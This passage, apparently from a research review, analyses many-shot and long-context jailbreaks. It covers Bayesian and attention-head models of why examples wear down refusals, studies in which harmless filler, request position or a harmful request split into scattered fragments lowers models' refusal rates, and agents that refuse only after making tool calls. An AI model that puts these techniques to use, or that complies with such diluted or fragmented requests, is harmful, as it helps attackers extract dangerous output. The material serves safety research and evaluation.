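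4. The bad part behaves badly after every possible prompt, with an expected score no higher than some negative number γ.

A prompt changes how much each part contributes to the next sentence. By Bayes' theorem, the odds in favour of the bad part after a prompt s are

w/(1 − w) × P_bad(s)/P_good(s).

If the attacker writes text that is typical of the bad part, each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of that part by about e^β, and after enough sentences it dominates no matter how small w was. To bring the expected score below γ + ε, for any positive ε, the attacker needs a prompt of at most (1/β)·(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences. This bound grows with the logarithm of 1/w, so making the behaviour a thousand times less likely at the start adds only 6.9/β sentences to it.

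Anil and colleagues describe the result as assuming that language models carry out Bayesian inference over their context. Using Bayes' theorem is a weaker assumption than this suggests, because a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, and the formula for the odds follows once the probabilities are a mixture. Some mixture is easy to find, since a probability distribution can be split in many ways. The assumption that needs evidence is that a real model can be split into parts that satisfy premises 3 and 4.

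Premise 4 is the one a developer would most want to make false. Training might teach a model to recognise a long run of harmful answers and refuse whatever comes next. A part of the model that produces harmful answers for a while and then starts refusing does not satisfy the premise. The theorem shows that such training has to do more than make harmful behaviour rare, but not that it is impossible.

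Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in for the bad part. They fine-tuned a copy of the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on statements that displayed an unwanted trait, such as disagreeableness. Then they gave text generated by this copy to the original chat model. On average over ten such texts, the original model's probabilities moved towards those of the copy, and it began to show the trait after about three sentences. This matches the theory, although the copy may differ from any bad part inside the original model.

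Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/w) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 across the traits they tested. With ε at 0.1, the formula then gives a prompt of one to seven sentences, which would fit into any context window. On these estimates, the theorem explains why alignment is fragile, but not why 16 harmful examples failed against Claude 2.0 while 200 often succeeded. It could explain that only if each example shifted the odds far less than a sentence did in the Llama 2 experiments.

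Wolf and colleagues also extended the theorem to conversations. The model's good replies stay in the prompt and count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to write more text to outweigh them. Invented dialogue may work partly because the attacker also writes the assistant's replies, which keeps the model's own refusals out of the prompt.

The shape of the curve is also a difficulty, because a power law declines gradually, but the model should switch from one part to the other fairly abruptly if each example multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The table compares the two using invented numbers. The power law is the first case from the earlier table, with C = 20, α = 0.5 and K = 0. The Bayesian figures are log(1 + e^(20 − 0.1815n)), the negative logarithm of the bad part's weight, which starts at about two in a billion.

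| Examples | Power law | Bayesian switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 18.2 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

Safety training also affects the curves differently. If training makes the harmful behaviour a thousand times less likely at the start, an attacker under the Bayesian curve needs 38 more examples, whatever the target success rate. Under the power law, the same change raises C from 20 to 26.9, and the attacker needs 1.8 times as many examples for any target.

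But averaging could hide an abrupt switch. If the model switched after 10 examples on some target questions and after 300 on others, the average over hundreds of questions would still fall gradually. Plotting a curve for each question would help settle this. Wolf and colleagues also relax premise 3 to let the parts become less distinguishable as the prompt grows, which can change how the required length depends on w.

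### A simplified attention head

Anil and colleagues derived a power law from a different starting point. Their simplified model is based on induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The simplified model works in three stages:

1. The early layers collect the information from each example at its last token.
2. One attention head gives equal weight to all these last tokens and passes on the average of what it finds there.
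3. The later layers combine this average with the final question and produce an answer.

If v_i is what the head would pass on from example i alone, its output after n examples is h_n = (1/n)·Σ v_i. With more examples, this average gets closer to the mean over all possible examples, and its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Over many prompts, errors in opposite directions cancel out to a first approximation. What remains depends on the square of the error, so the expected success rate approaches its limit as

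P_n ≈ P_∞ + c/n,

where c is a constant. This is a power law with an exponent of −1. If P_∞ is greater than 0, the negative log-likelihood approaches its own limit at the same rate.

A related mechanism also leads to an exponent of −1. Attention heads always give some weight to the special token that marks the start of the text, and that token's share of attention falls roughly as 1/n as the number of examples, n, grows.

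Unlike Chen and colleagues' formula, this derivation gives a reason why more examples should help: they make the average less noisy and draw attention away from the start of the text. But the derivation doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds. P_∞ can be low, and if c is positive, the success rate falls as the attacker adds examples.

The derivation shows that a simple attention mechanism can produce a power law, but it describes the results for Claude 2.0 poorly. It gives the same exponent for every model and task, while Anil and colleagues found larger exponents in larger models. It also fits the success rates poorly. On requests for help with deception, the attack succeeded 37% of the time with 64 examples and 73% with 205. A curve of the form P_∞ + c/n through these two points gives 63% for 128 examples, where the measured rate was 51%, and a negative rate for 16 examples. The error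 at 16 matters less because the formula is an approximation for large n. Anil and colleagues left tests of these mechanisms to future work.

### Examples as evidence about the task

Arora and colleagues replied to the power law with a curve derived from Bayes' theorem. They treat a language model as uncertain about which task it is doing. Each task has a prior, the probability the model gives it before seeing any examples, and each example shifts the probabilities towards the tasks that would make it likely. In a version with two tasks, the probability of the next correct example after n examples is

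[ρ·p^(kn+1) + (1 − ρ)·q^(kn+1)] / [ρ·p^(kn) + (1 − ρ)·q^(kn)].

Here ρ is the prior probability of the task the examples demonstrate, p is the probability of the example under that task, and q is its probability under the other task. The coefficient k sets how much evidence each example provides. With no examples, the formula gives the average of p and q, weighted by the priors. When n is large and p is greater than q, the result approaches p.

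This theorem describes an ideal Bayesian learner, so whether language models behave like one is an empirical question. Arora and colleagues first trained small models on artificial text from five known sources. They fitted their law, the two power laws and an S-shaped logistic curve to the first 5% of each learning curve, and used the fits to predict the rest. They then fitted the four laws to complete curves from seven Gemma and Llama models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on harmless and harmful tasks. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the average measured probability.

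| Law | Prediction, small models | Fit, Gemma and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 6.2 | 16.8 |
| Bounded power law | 11.4 | 16.4 |
| Logistic | 8.1 | 16.0 |
| Bayesian | 4.9 | 16.3 |

The Bayesian law made the best predictions for the small models, and the priors it recovered were roughly equal, as expected from the training text. On the Gemma and Llama models, most of the differences between the laws were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian account is compatible with how language models behave, but don't claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian learners. They also point to earlier studies of small models trained on artificial data. Some of these studies described in-context learning as a form of gradient descent, and others described it as different algorithms depending on the task and model size.

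The experiments limited prompts to 4,000 tokens for the Gemma models and about 8,000 for the Llama models, which is short by current standards. They also discarded the last tenth because many models got worse near the end. The results therefore don't show which law would hold at hundreds of thousands of tokens, where the laws could differ most.

Arora and colleagues also argue that the simplified attention model can't be the real mechanism, because it yields only a power law, while curves that level off at both ends fit real models better. The ordinary power law did have the largest average error on the Gemma and Llama models, but only by a small margin. And the attention model was meant only as an approximation for large numbers of examples, so errors at very small numbers don't refute it. Its fixed exponent is a more serious problem.

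A Bayesian law fitted to the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave the instruction-tuned version a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but enough examples still overcame that prior. This interpretation depends on the Bayesian law being right, and other laws fitted about as well.

The formula also assumes that all the examples are identical, but those in a many-shot prompt differ widely. The general Bayesian idea can still apply to varied examples, and it may explain why Anil and colleagues needed examples from several categories to transfer the attack to a new topic. An assistant that answers harmful questions only about discrimination is just as likely to produce examples about discrimination as one that answers any harmful question, so those examples can't distinguish between the two, while a varied set rules out the narrower assistant.

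## What harmless filler does to refusals

Adding examples to a many-shot prompt also makes the prompt longer, so a rising success rate could be due to the examples or to the extra text. Researchers can separate the two with filler, text that lengthens a prompt without stating or demonstrating anything harmful. If filler works as well as harmful examples, attackers don't need to collect hundreds of harmful answers, and a filter that scans prompts for harmful content can detect only the request itself. Users could also accidentally weaken a model's refusals by attaching a long report.

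### Four possible explanations

A model might refuse less often in a long prompt for at least four reasons, which lead to different predictions:

- The model learns from examples in the prompt. Meaningless text should then have no effect, though harmless questions with answers might still teach the model to answer whatever comes next.
- Filler dilutes the request. Any filler should then work, and more of it should work better.
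- The request is in an unusual position. If refusal training mostly used prompts that end with the request, moving the request should change the refusal rate even when the rest of the prompt stays the same.
- The model loses ability. It should then do worse on harmless tasks too, and when it doesn't refuse, its answers should be less useful to an attacker.

A simple calculation shows how dilution could work. In the standard formula for attention, a token's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Suppose a request has m tokens and the filler has n, and an attention head scores each token of the request higher than each token of the filler by d. The request's share of that head's attention is then

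m / (m + n·e^(−d)).

With a request of 30 tokens and 20,000 tokens of filler, the share is 0.15% if d is 0, 1.1% if d is 2 and 18% if d is 5. Filler on the same subject as the request should dilute it more than random text does, because it probably scores closer to the request. Dilution isn't inevitable, though, because d has to grow by only 0.7 to keep the share the same when the filler doubles in length.

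### Filler after a malicious instruction

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of fillers. They built prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, each with an opening instruction, a long middle part and a harmful request at the end. They varied the middle part but kept the same 50 requests, after removing any that models would answer without an attack. The main experiments used six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

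The table shows the success rate in per cent for the largest Llama model, Llama-3.1-70B, by approximate prompt length. The meaningless text was "lorem ipsum", the Latin-like placeholder that designers use. Without filler, the rate was about 3%.

| Middle part of the prompt | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 85 |
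| Harmless questions and answers | 90 | 57 | 45 | 33 | 1 | 0 | 33 |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 61 | 58 | 47 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Essays | 21 | 86 | 91 | 79 | 47 | 17 | 15 |
| Meaningless continuous text | 47 | 48 | 56 | 45 | 28 | 29 | 95 |

From 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, every harmless filler did far better than the harmful examples. Kim and colleagues describe a curve with an early weak point, a decline, and a rebound near the maximum length. With questions and answers, the weak point came at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, where harmful examples reached 49% on this model. With continuous text, it came later, at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

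One study concludes that context length matters more than what the context contains. In one test, the researchers filled 128,000 tokens with 128 long, 512 medium or 2,048 short harmful examples. The success rates on Llama-3.1-70B were 88%, 85% and 80%, respectively, so using sixteen times as many examples made little difference at that length.

But every filler test began with a malicious instruction that told the model its safety rules no longer applied and it should answer everything. The results therefore show that filler can make a short jailbreak work better, but they don't show that filler can defeat refusals by itself. Kim and colleagues tested a harmless instruction only with harmful examples. In those tests, no model went above 10% at 64,000 tokens or less. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B rose to 92% and Llama-3.1-70B to 78%, while three of the other four models stayed below 5%.

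Much of the effect doesn't need a long context window either. A single harmless question and answer raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-70B from 3% to 83%, and at about 250 tokens it would have fitted easily into any context window of early 2023.

The pattern also varied widely between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, no harmless filler got above 44% at any length, and at 128,000 tokens none got above about 5%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the content clearly mattered at full length. Harmful examples reached 87%, harmless ones 71% and essays 68%, but the two kinds of meaningless text reached only 10% and 18%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers tested with its safety filters off, rose from 16% with a short prompt to 49% as they added essays, then fell to 1% at the longest length.

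The rebound at 128,000 tokens needs particular caution because the models may produce poor text at the limit of their context windows. GPT-4o was instructed to judge mainly whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so the success rates are close to non-refusal rates, and a confused answer could count as a success. GPT-4o was 96% accurate on 500 samples, but those came from existing datasets, not from overlong prompts. The models were also not tested on harmless tasks at the same lengths, which would have shown how much ability they had left. With only 50 requests, rates near 50% have a 95% margin of error of about ±14 percentage points.

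Learning from examples can't fully explain these results, since lorem ipsum contains no examples to learn from. Kim and colleagues suggest that models pick up a general tendency to respond, whatever the content. This explanation fits the harmless questions and answers better than the continuous text. Simple dilution of the request doesn't fit well either, because the attack's success rate should then keep rising with length, but it fell between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens. The filler may dilute the malicious instruction as well as the request, so that a small amount would weaken the refusal before larger amounts weakened the jailbreak. Running the same fillers without the malicious instruction would test this.

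Safety training may have created part of the weakness. Kim and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with its base version, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. In the base version, harmful examples raised the attack's success rate and harmless ones did not. In the finished model, only harmless examples raised it. Meta's training against many-shot jailbreaking may have made the model more likely to refuse after harmful examples in particular.

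### Filler on the same subject as the request

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) followed a harmful request with a long, harmless text on the same subject. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the text, which did not contain the answer. They tested 80 requests from HarmBench and reported both non-refusal rates and attack success rates.

The table compares the attack success rates, in per cent, of this method, many-shot jailbreaking and the rewriting attack PAIR. The top row shows results for the request with no added text.

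| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 23.7 | 23.7 | 58 | 23 |
| PAIR | 22.0 | 34.6 | 41.3 | 15.3 |
| Many-shot | 45.0 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 50.0 |
| Related harmless text | 58.8 | 42.5 | 54.5 | 28.8 |

The method clearly worked on the Llama and Qwen models. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gain was about five requests out of 80, which could be chance, and many-shot jailbreaking did much better. On Mistral-7B, related text beat the other two attacks but did slightly worse than asking directly.

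PAIR was a weak baseline here, doing worse than the plain request on three of the four models. Shah and colleagues also used each target model as the attacker, so small models had to generate the rewritten requests. The table is good evidence that harmless text can help an attacker, but not that it beats the best short attack.

As the prompts grew longer, Mistral-7B refused less often, but the attack success rate fell slightly. Shah and colleagues conclude that the longer context made the model less likely to refuse harmful tasks but also worse at doing them.

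They name context length itself as a main cause of weaker refusals, but one of their experiments counts against this. When they replaced the related text with unrelated web-page code, the effect was much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, the only model on which they ran this comparison. They suggest that related text draws a model's attention away from the harmful request, while the model largely ignores unrelated text. This explanation matches the dilution formula with a smaller d for related text, but it remains a hypothesis.

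Their long prompts, unlike the short ones, also asked the model to base its answer on the accompanying text. This makes a harmful request look like a question about a document, which might weaken refusals even if the document were short.

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on short documents. Each of its 1,543 cases has one or more web documents on a sensitive subject and an instruction that crowd workers wrote to provoke an unsafe answer. The documents in a case average 5,424 words, or roughly 7,000 to 9,000 tokens by Google's rule of thumb. Hadeliya and colleagues give a lower figure of 5,000 tokens for the benchmark.

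Lu and colleagues tested the effect of document length by taking 200 cases with documents of over 8,000 words and cutting the documents down to their most relevant paragraphs. The safety rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply once the prompt contained about 500 words of related text, then barely changed as more was added. The safety rates of the Llama-3.1 models kept falling as the text grew.

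They also tested whether the text's relevance matters by giving four models the same 400 instructions with no text, random words, a document on another subject, or the original document. All four models were least safe with the original document. The difference was considerable for the GPT-4o models, but the kind of text mattered relatively little for the Llama-3.1 models. Documents greatly reduced the Llama models' safety rates on the full benchmark, so random words probably caused much of the same reduction. This is the best evidence that length alone can weaken refusals without a malicious instruction.

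However, these documents are not pure filler. A web page about money laundering may contain information that makes an unsafe answer easier to write, or it may make the request look like ordinary research.

### Where the request stands

Shah and colleagues placed the harmful request at different positions in 20,000-token prompts, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, both the non-refusal rate and the attack success rate fell steadily as the request moved from the beginning to the end. On Qwen2.5-7B, a request near the middle produced the fewest refusals and the fewest successes, apparently because the model overlooked it.

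Dilution can't easily explain the Llama result, because the request made up the same share of every prompt. Shah and colleagues suggest that in safety training a refusal usually comes right after the request, so a model may not have learned to refuse when thousands of tokens separate the two.

Shah and colleagues also tested the effect of position on an agent that used GPT-4o to operate a web browser. They put the harmful goal either before or after the rest of the prompt, which described the current page, the available actions and the steps already taken. The agent carried out more harmful goals when the goal came first. This held for plain requests, human rewrites, optimised strings and a prefix attack. They recommend putting the user's request at the end of a long prompt. A developer can do this when the application assembles the prompt, but an attacker can still add filler after the request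 within a single message.

Experiments by Hadeliya and colleagues seem to show the opposite. Their agents scored lower on harmful tasks when filler came after the task description than when it came before. But the scores depended on completing several steps with tools, while a HarmBench request usually needs only one written answer. An agent that lost track of its instructions would score low even if it never refused.

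### When the model can no longer do the task

Hadeliya and colleagues gave agents both harmful and harmless tasks to distinguish refusals from a lack of ability. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark with 44 basic tasks and simulated tools, in its easiest form, where the prompt includes each step and the first tool to use. The filler was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia and textbook passages about the task's subject, or descriptions of other tasks. The table summarises the results with random tokens after the task description, up to 200,000 tokens unless otherwise noted.

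| Model | Advertised window (tokens) | Refusals of harmful tasks | Scores on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1,000,000 | rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2,000,000 | fell from about 80% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | dipped slightly, then rose near the limit | fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test |

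The paper is inconsistent about how far Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell. The abstract gives a rate of about 10% with 200,000 tokens of filler, but the body reports that the rate halved, which would leave it at about 40%. Either would be a large fall, but it wouldn't mean that the agent did more harm, because its scores on both harmful and harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

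Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of GPT-4.1-nano's refusals, so its rising refusal rate isn't clear evidence of better safety. A model that gets a task followed by 200,000 random tokens may well reply that it can't help. When they increased the filler to 800,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano refused less often than at 200,000 but did even worse at its tasks.

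DeepSeek-V3.1 was the only one of the four agents that filler appears to have made more useful to an attacker. With up to 50,000 tokens of filler, it scored slightly higher on harmful tasks and refused slightly less often, while remaining competent at harmless ones.

A refusal may also come too late. In some runs, the agent made one or more tool calls before refusing, so it might already have searched for information or contacted an outside service. These late refusals made up a larger share of all refusals in longer contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. A refusal rate that counts them as safe overstates how well the agent is protected.

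The results also show that a model's usable window can be much shorter than the advertised one. Grok 4 Fast broke down after 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, or 2.5% to 5% of its window. GPT-4.1-nano had lost half its score on harmless tasks at 20% of its window. DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the smallest advertised window, lost the least. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that training on mostly short sequences could explain the collapse.

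An attacker who wants an agent to carry out a complicated task therefore has to stay within the context length at which the agent still works. An attacker who wants a single written answer may have more room, though long prompts also reduced the success rate on Mistral-7B. This accidental protection will shrink as developers improve long-context performance, because a model that can complete a harmless task over a million tokens can probably complete a harmful one too, unless it refuses.

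The exact figures call for some caution. Random tokens are a harsher test of ability than most real documents. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction, followed by related passages, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. The researchers also reached three of the four models through an intermediary, so outside safety filters may have affected the refusal rates. All four models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for late-2026 models.

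In a related early result, Shah and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly, but was more likely to comply when the request was part of a long history of earlier steps. Such a history includes actions and tool results, so the change can't be attributed to length alone.

### Safety scores with whole documents

On the full LongSafety benchmark, all 16 models gave safe answers less often with documents than without. To count a case as safe, Lu and colleagues required one safe answer without documents but two with them, one with the instruction before the text and one with it after.

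This makes the difference look larger than it is. If documents had no effect and the two answers were independent, a model that is safe 90% of the time without documents would score only 81% with them. The last column of the table shows this expected score for six of the models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Instruction alone | With documents | Expected if documents had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
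| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9 | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6 | 19.1 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 55.1 |

The stricter rule could account for most of the drop in Claude 3.5 Haiku but only about a third of the drop in Llama-3.1-8B. In practice the two answers are probably similar, so the rule accounts for less of the drop than this calculation allows.

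The scores without documents may also be too high. Nearly a quarter of the instructions are requests for a summary or a rewrite, and a model can't easily give an unsafe summary of a text it doesn't have. Even so, a short safety test would have missed large differences between models. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored within a point of each other on the instructions alone but 27 points apart with documents.

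A separate benchmark, LongSafetyBench, has longer prompts, averaging 41,900 tokens. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) present it in a different paper that is also titled *LongSafety*. It has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions covering ten kinds of task. The answer options usually correspond to misunderstanding the task, missing the relevant information, noticing the danger but responding unsafely, and responding safely.

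Raising the maximum prompt length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made little difference to how often six small open models chose the safe response. Llama-3.1-8B chose it 6 points more often, Llama-3.2-3B chose it 5 points less often, and the other four changed by less than 2 points. But Huang and colleagues cut text from the middle of overlong prompts, so a higher limit meant cutting less, not adding filler. The prompts averaged 41,900 tokens, so many were probably short enough that going from 64,000 to 128,000 changed nothing. Choosing the safe option from a list is also easier than writing a safe answer, so these results are weak evidence that length doesn't matter.

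### Where the studies disagree

The studies reach different conclusions about relevance, diversity and the direction in which refusals move. Their designs differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Setting | Place of the request | Main filler | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | chat, after a malicious instruction | end | unrelated or meaningless | mostly whether the model accepted the request |
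| Shah and colleagues | chat | beginning, except in position tests | related | non-refusal and attack success |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | agents with tools | before or after the filler | random tokens | refusals and completed steps |
| Lu and colleagues | chat | before and after the text | related documents | safe answers |

Kim and colleagues found that unrelated and even meaningless text could work very well, while Shah and colleagues found that unrelated text did little. The malicious instruction could explain the difference, because it already pushed the model towards answering, and a little extra text may have been enough to make it answer. Neither team tested the other's filler under its own conditions.

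The results of Shah and colleagues and Lu and colleagues are harder to reconcile, since both teams used Llama-3.1 models without a malicious instruction. The filler's relevance mattered a lot in the first team's results and relatively little in the second's. This may be because HarmBench requests are plainly harmful, whereas LongSafety includes biased opinions and sensitive political topics, which models probably refuse less firmly. If so, length alone may be enough to overcome a weak refusal, while overcoming a firm one takes related text or some other form of pressure.

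The disagreement about diversity concerns harmful examples, not filler. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for mixed topics, although Anil and colleagues needed varied examples for the attack to work on a new topic. Kim and colleagues point out that their examples came from public datasets, while an unaligned model wrote the earlier ones, so novelty may matter. The malicious instruction to answer any question is another likely reason, since it left varied examples little to add.

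Their results also suggest that topic matters. When they filled the window of Llama-3.1-70B with examples on one topic, the success rate ranged from 43% for discrimination to 100% for crime. With 50 requests, that gap is far too large to be chance.

Part of the disagreement about whether filler raises or lowers refusal rates comes from the models' different starting rates. GPT-4.1-nano refused only about 5% of harmful tasks without filler, so its rate had little room to fall, while Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and had little room to rise. The kind of filler probably matters too. Related prose can make a harmful request look like a normal question about a document, but a long run of random tokens mostly makes the prompt harder to understand. Some models may respond to that by refusing, others by rambling or doing nothing useful.

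## Harmful requests spread across a long prompt

All the attacks described so far state the harmful request somewhere in the prompt, but an attacker can also leave it out. Suppose a user gives a model three emails: a restaurant booking for Friday, a request that six colleagues keep Friday free without telling Maria, and a note that Maria turns 40 this week. None of them mentions a surprise party, but any competent reader will infer one. Similarly, an inferred objective is a harmful aim that no single passage states and that the model can infer only by combining several passages.

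The model has to infer the objective of a harmful request spread across a long prompt, but it can recognise an explicit request from one sentence, even when that sentence is buried in a long document. A many-shot prompt also ends with an explicit request. Gradual escalation takes several turns rather than a single prompt. In Crescendo, an attack that *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (2026) uses as a baseline, the attacker opens with a harmless question on the subject and builds on the model's answers.

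An attack that leaves the model to infer a harmful objective from a long prompt most closely resembles a decomposition attack, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, sends them separately and combines the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) studies attackers who spread the requests over several accounts, so that no conversation contains the whole task. In the long-prompt attack, the model combines the pieces itself and has all the evidence in its context window. In that respect a long window could help the defender, provided the model judges the passages as a whole.

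### Dividing 100 requests

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested whether models do this. They took 100 requests from AdvBench and prepared each in four versions. One, the control, states the request word for word in a single passage. The others divide it into two, three or four fragments:

- Two fragments complement each other, and the model only has to put them together.
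- Three fragments form a chain, in which each depends on the one before.
- With four fragments, the model has to work out an unstated intermediate idea before it can make sense of the rest.

One language model generated the fragments, and another checked all 300 divided requests. No fragment contained a complete request, and in 295 cases the fragments together implied the original request. In 161 cases, however, at least one fragment suggested something harmful.

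The researchers scattered the fragments at random through text from books to make prompts of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. They also tested the fragments without any filler. Every prompt ended with the same neutral request to put the information together.

Another model scored each response from 1 to 5. Only a 5, meaning the response completely fulfilled the harmful request, counted as unsafe, so the "safety ratio" is the share of responses that scored below 5. A response with prohibited content that doesn't achieve the attacker's purpose gets a 4 and counts as safe, and so does a confused answer. The safety ratio is therefore closer to the reverse of an attack success rate than to a refusal rate.

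The table shows average safety ratios for the 15 models, in per cent.

| Version of the request | No filler | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 100 | 95 |
| Two fragments | 60 | 45 |
| Three fragments | 54 | 41 |
| Four fragments | 52 | 40 |

Most of the gap between explicit and divided requests comes from dividing the request rather than from the prompt's length. The gap was 44 percentage points without filler and 53 points at 64,000 tokens, so about five sixths of it was already present in a prompt short enough to fit in the context window of any early-2023 model. Length added about 8 points, and the full increase had appeared by 16,000 tokens.

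Fu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the 100 requests. The 95% interval for the gap was 40 to 48 points without filler and 49 to 56 points at both longer lengths. They caution that these intervals alone don't show that the increase is statistically significant. But the intervals don't overlap, so the choice of requests probably doesn't explain the increase.

The comparison with explicit requests has a more serious weakness. The researchers allowed technical details in the fragments, so the fragments often contain parts of the answer as well as the aim. A model can therefore score a 5 on a divided request largely by arranging material the attacker supplied, but it has to produce that material itself when the request is explicit. Models may be more willing to organise dangerous information than to provide it. Testing a prompt that contains both the explicit request and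 the same fragments would help separate this effect from the effect of leaving the aim unstated. If models refused that prompt, the gap would probably be due to the unstated aim.

An attacker who can write the fragments already knows much of the answer, which limits what they gain from the attack. The version with four fragments comes closest to giving them a real gain because the model has to supply a missing idea.

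### Differences between models

The averages hide two patterns. The next table gives safety ratios, as percentages, for requests split into four fragments. GPT-oss-20b and GPT-oss-120b are open models from OpenAI.

| Model | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92 | 67 | 78 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 48 | 37 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 86 | 59 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 54 | 42 |
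| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 29 | 61 | 64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 11 | 14 |

Gemini 3 Flash fulfilled most of the divided requests even without filler, so longer prompts could not raise its compliance much further. GPT-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled the short versions fairly well, but their scores fell by more than 40 points on the longer ones. Length accounts for most of the weakness in these two models, so their results are better evidence than the averages that long input can cause failures that short input can't.

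Qwen3-Next's safety ratio more than doubled as prompts got longer. The model may have recognised more of the harmful aims, or it may have lost track of the fragments and given answers that were no use to an attacker. The ratio counts both outcomes as safe. GPT-5.2's ratio partly recovered between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, but with 100 requests per condition, the 11-point rise could be partly chance.

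Fu and colleagues also repeated the test on all 520 AdvBench requests with GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. The models' average safety ratio for divided requests fell from 81% without filler to 57% at 16,000 tokens and 47% at 64,000, while the ratio for explicit requests stayed above 97%. Using a different model to generate the fragments changed the results for GPT-oss-20b by an average of 3.4 points.

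The effect was smaller on 100 requests from HarmBench. Averaged over the three divisions, GPT-oss-120b fell from 94% to 69% at 64,000 tokens, compared with 91% to 40% on the original 100 requests. The direction of the effect seems stable for these models, but its size depends heavily on the requests. The original team ran all these repeats, and there doesn't appear to be an independent replication yet.

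The tests also stop at 64,000 tokens, about 6% of a million-token window. The averages barely changed between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, so they give no basis for predicting a further fall at a million. The 15 models tested are older than the leading models of late 2026.

### Did the models find the fragments?

A model can't judge an aim it has failed to reconstruct. Let r be the probability that it finds and combines the fragments, and c the probability that it fulfils the request once it has done so. Then

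safety ratio = 1 − r·c.

A model that fails to find the fragments has a lower r and looks safer. This failure therefore can't explain a low safety ratio, unless the model scored well by copying fragments without understanding how they fit together. But it could explain a high ratio, or one that rises with length, as Qwen3-Next's does.

To estimate r, the share of divided requests a model reconstructs, Fu and colleagues divided harmless objectives from similar fields in the same ways. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash reconstructed 95% to 100% of them at every length, and GPT-oss-20b also did well. If r is at least 0.95 for harmful requests too, then at 64,000 tokens GPT-oss-120b fulfilled 60% to 63% of the divided requests it reconstructed. The reported rates for the first two models are all either 95% or 100%, which suggests only about 20 objectives per condition. The estimate of r is therefore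 rough, but a somewhat lower r would only slightly change the 60% to 63% figure.

The researchers did not run this control on Qwen3-Next, where it would have been most useful. Sainath's *When Long Contexts Break Logic* uses a sharper control for errors in long prompts, removing the evidence but keeping the prompt's format and length. This helps to distinguish a model that ignores the evidence from one that combines it wrongly or is biased towards a particular answer.

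GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio stayed roughly the same whether Fu and colleagues placed the fragments near the start, in the early or late middle, or near the end of the prompt. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found that position had a strong effect for explicit requests.

Whether the fragments were next to each other mattered more, at least for GPT-oss-120b. Its average safety ratio was 91% without filler. In 16,000-token prompts, the ratio fell to 79% when the fragments were kept together within the filler and to 58% when they were scattered through it. Spreading them over a quarter of the prompt had about the same effect as spreading them over all of it. GPT-oss-20b was only slightly safer when the fragments were together than when they were scattered.

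The kind of filler also mattered. In an earlier version of the paper, replacing the book text with harmless background on the same subject as the request raised GPT-oss-120b's average safety ratio at 64,000 tokens from 40% to 72%. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found that related text weakened refusals of explicit requests more than unrelated text did. The two results are compatible, because related text can help a model recognise an unstated aim, but the model doesn't need that help when the request is explicit.

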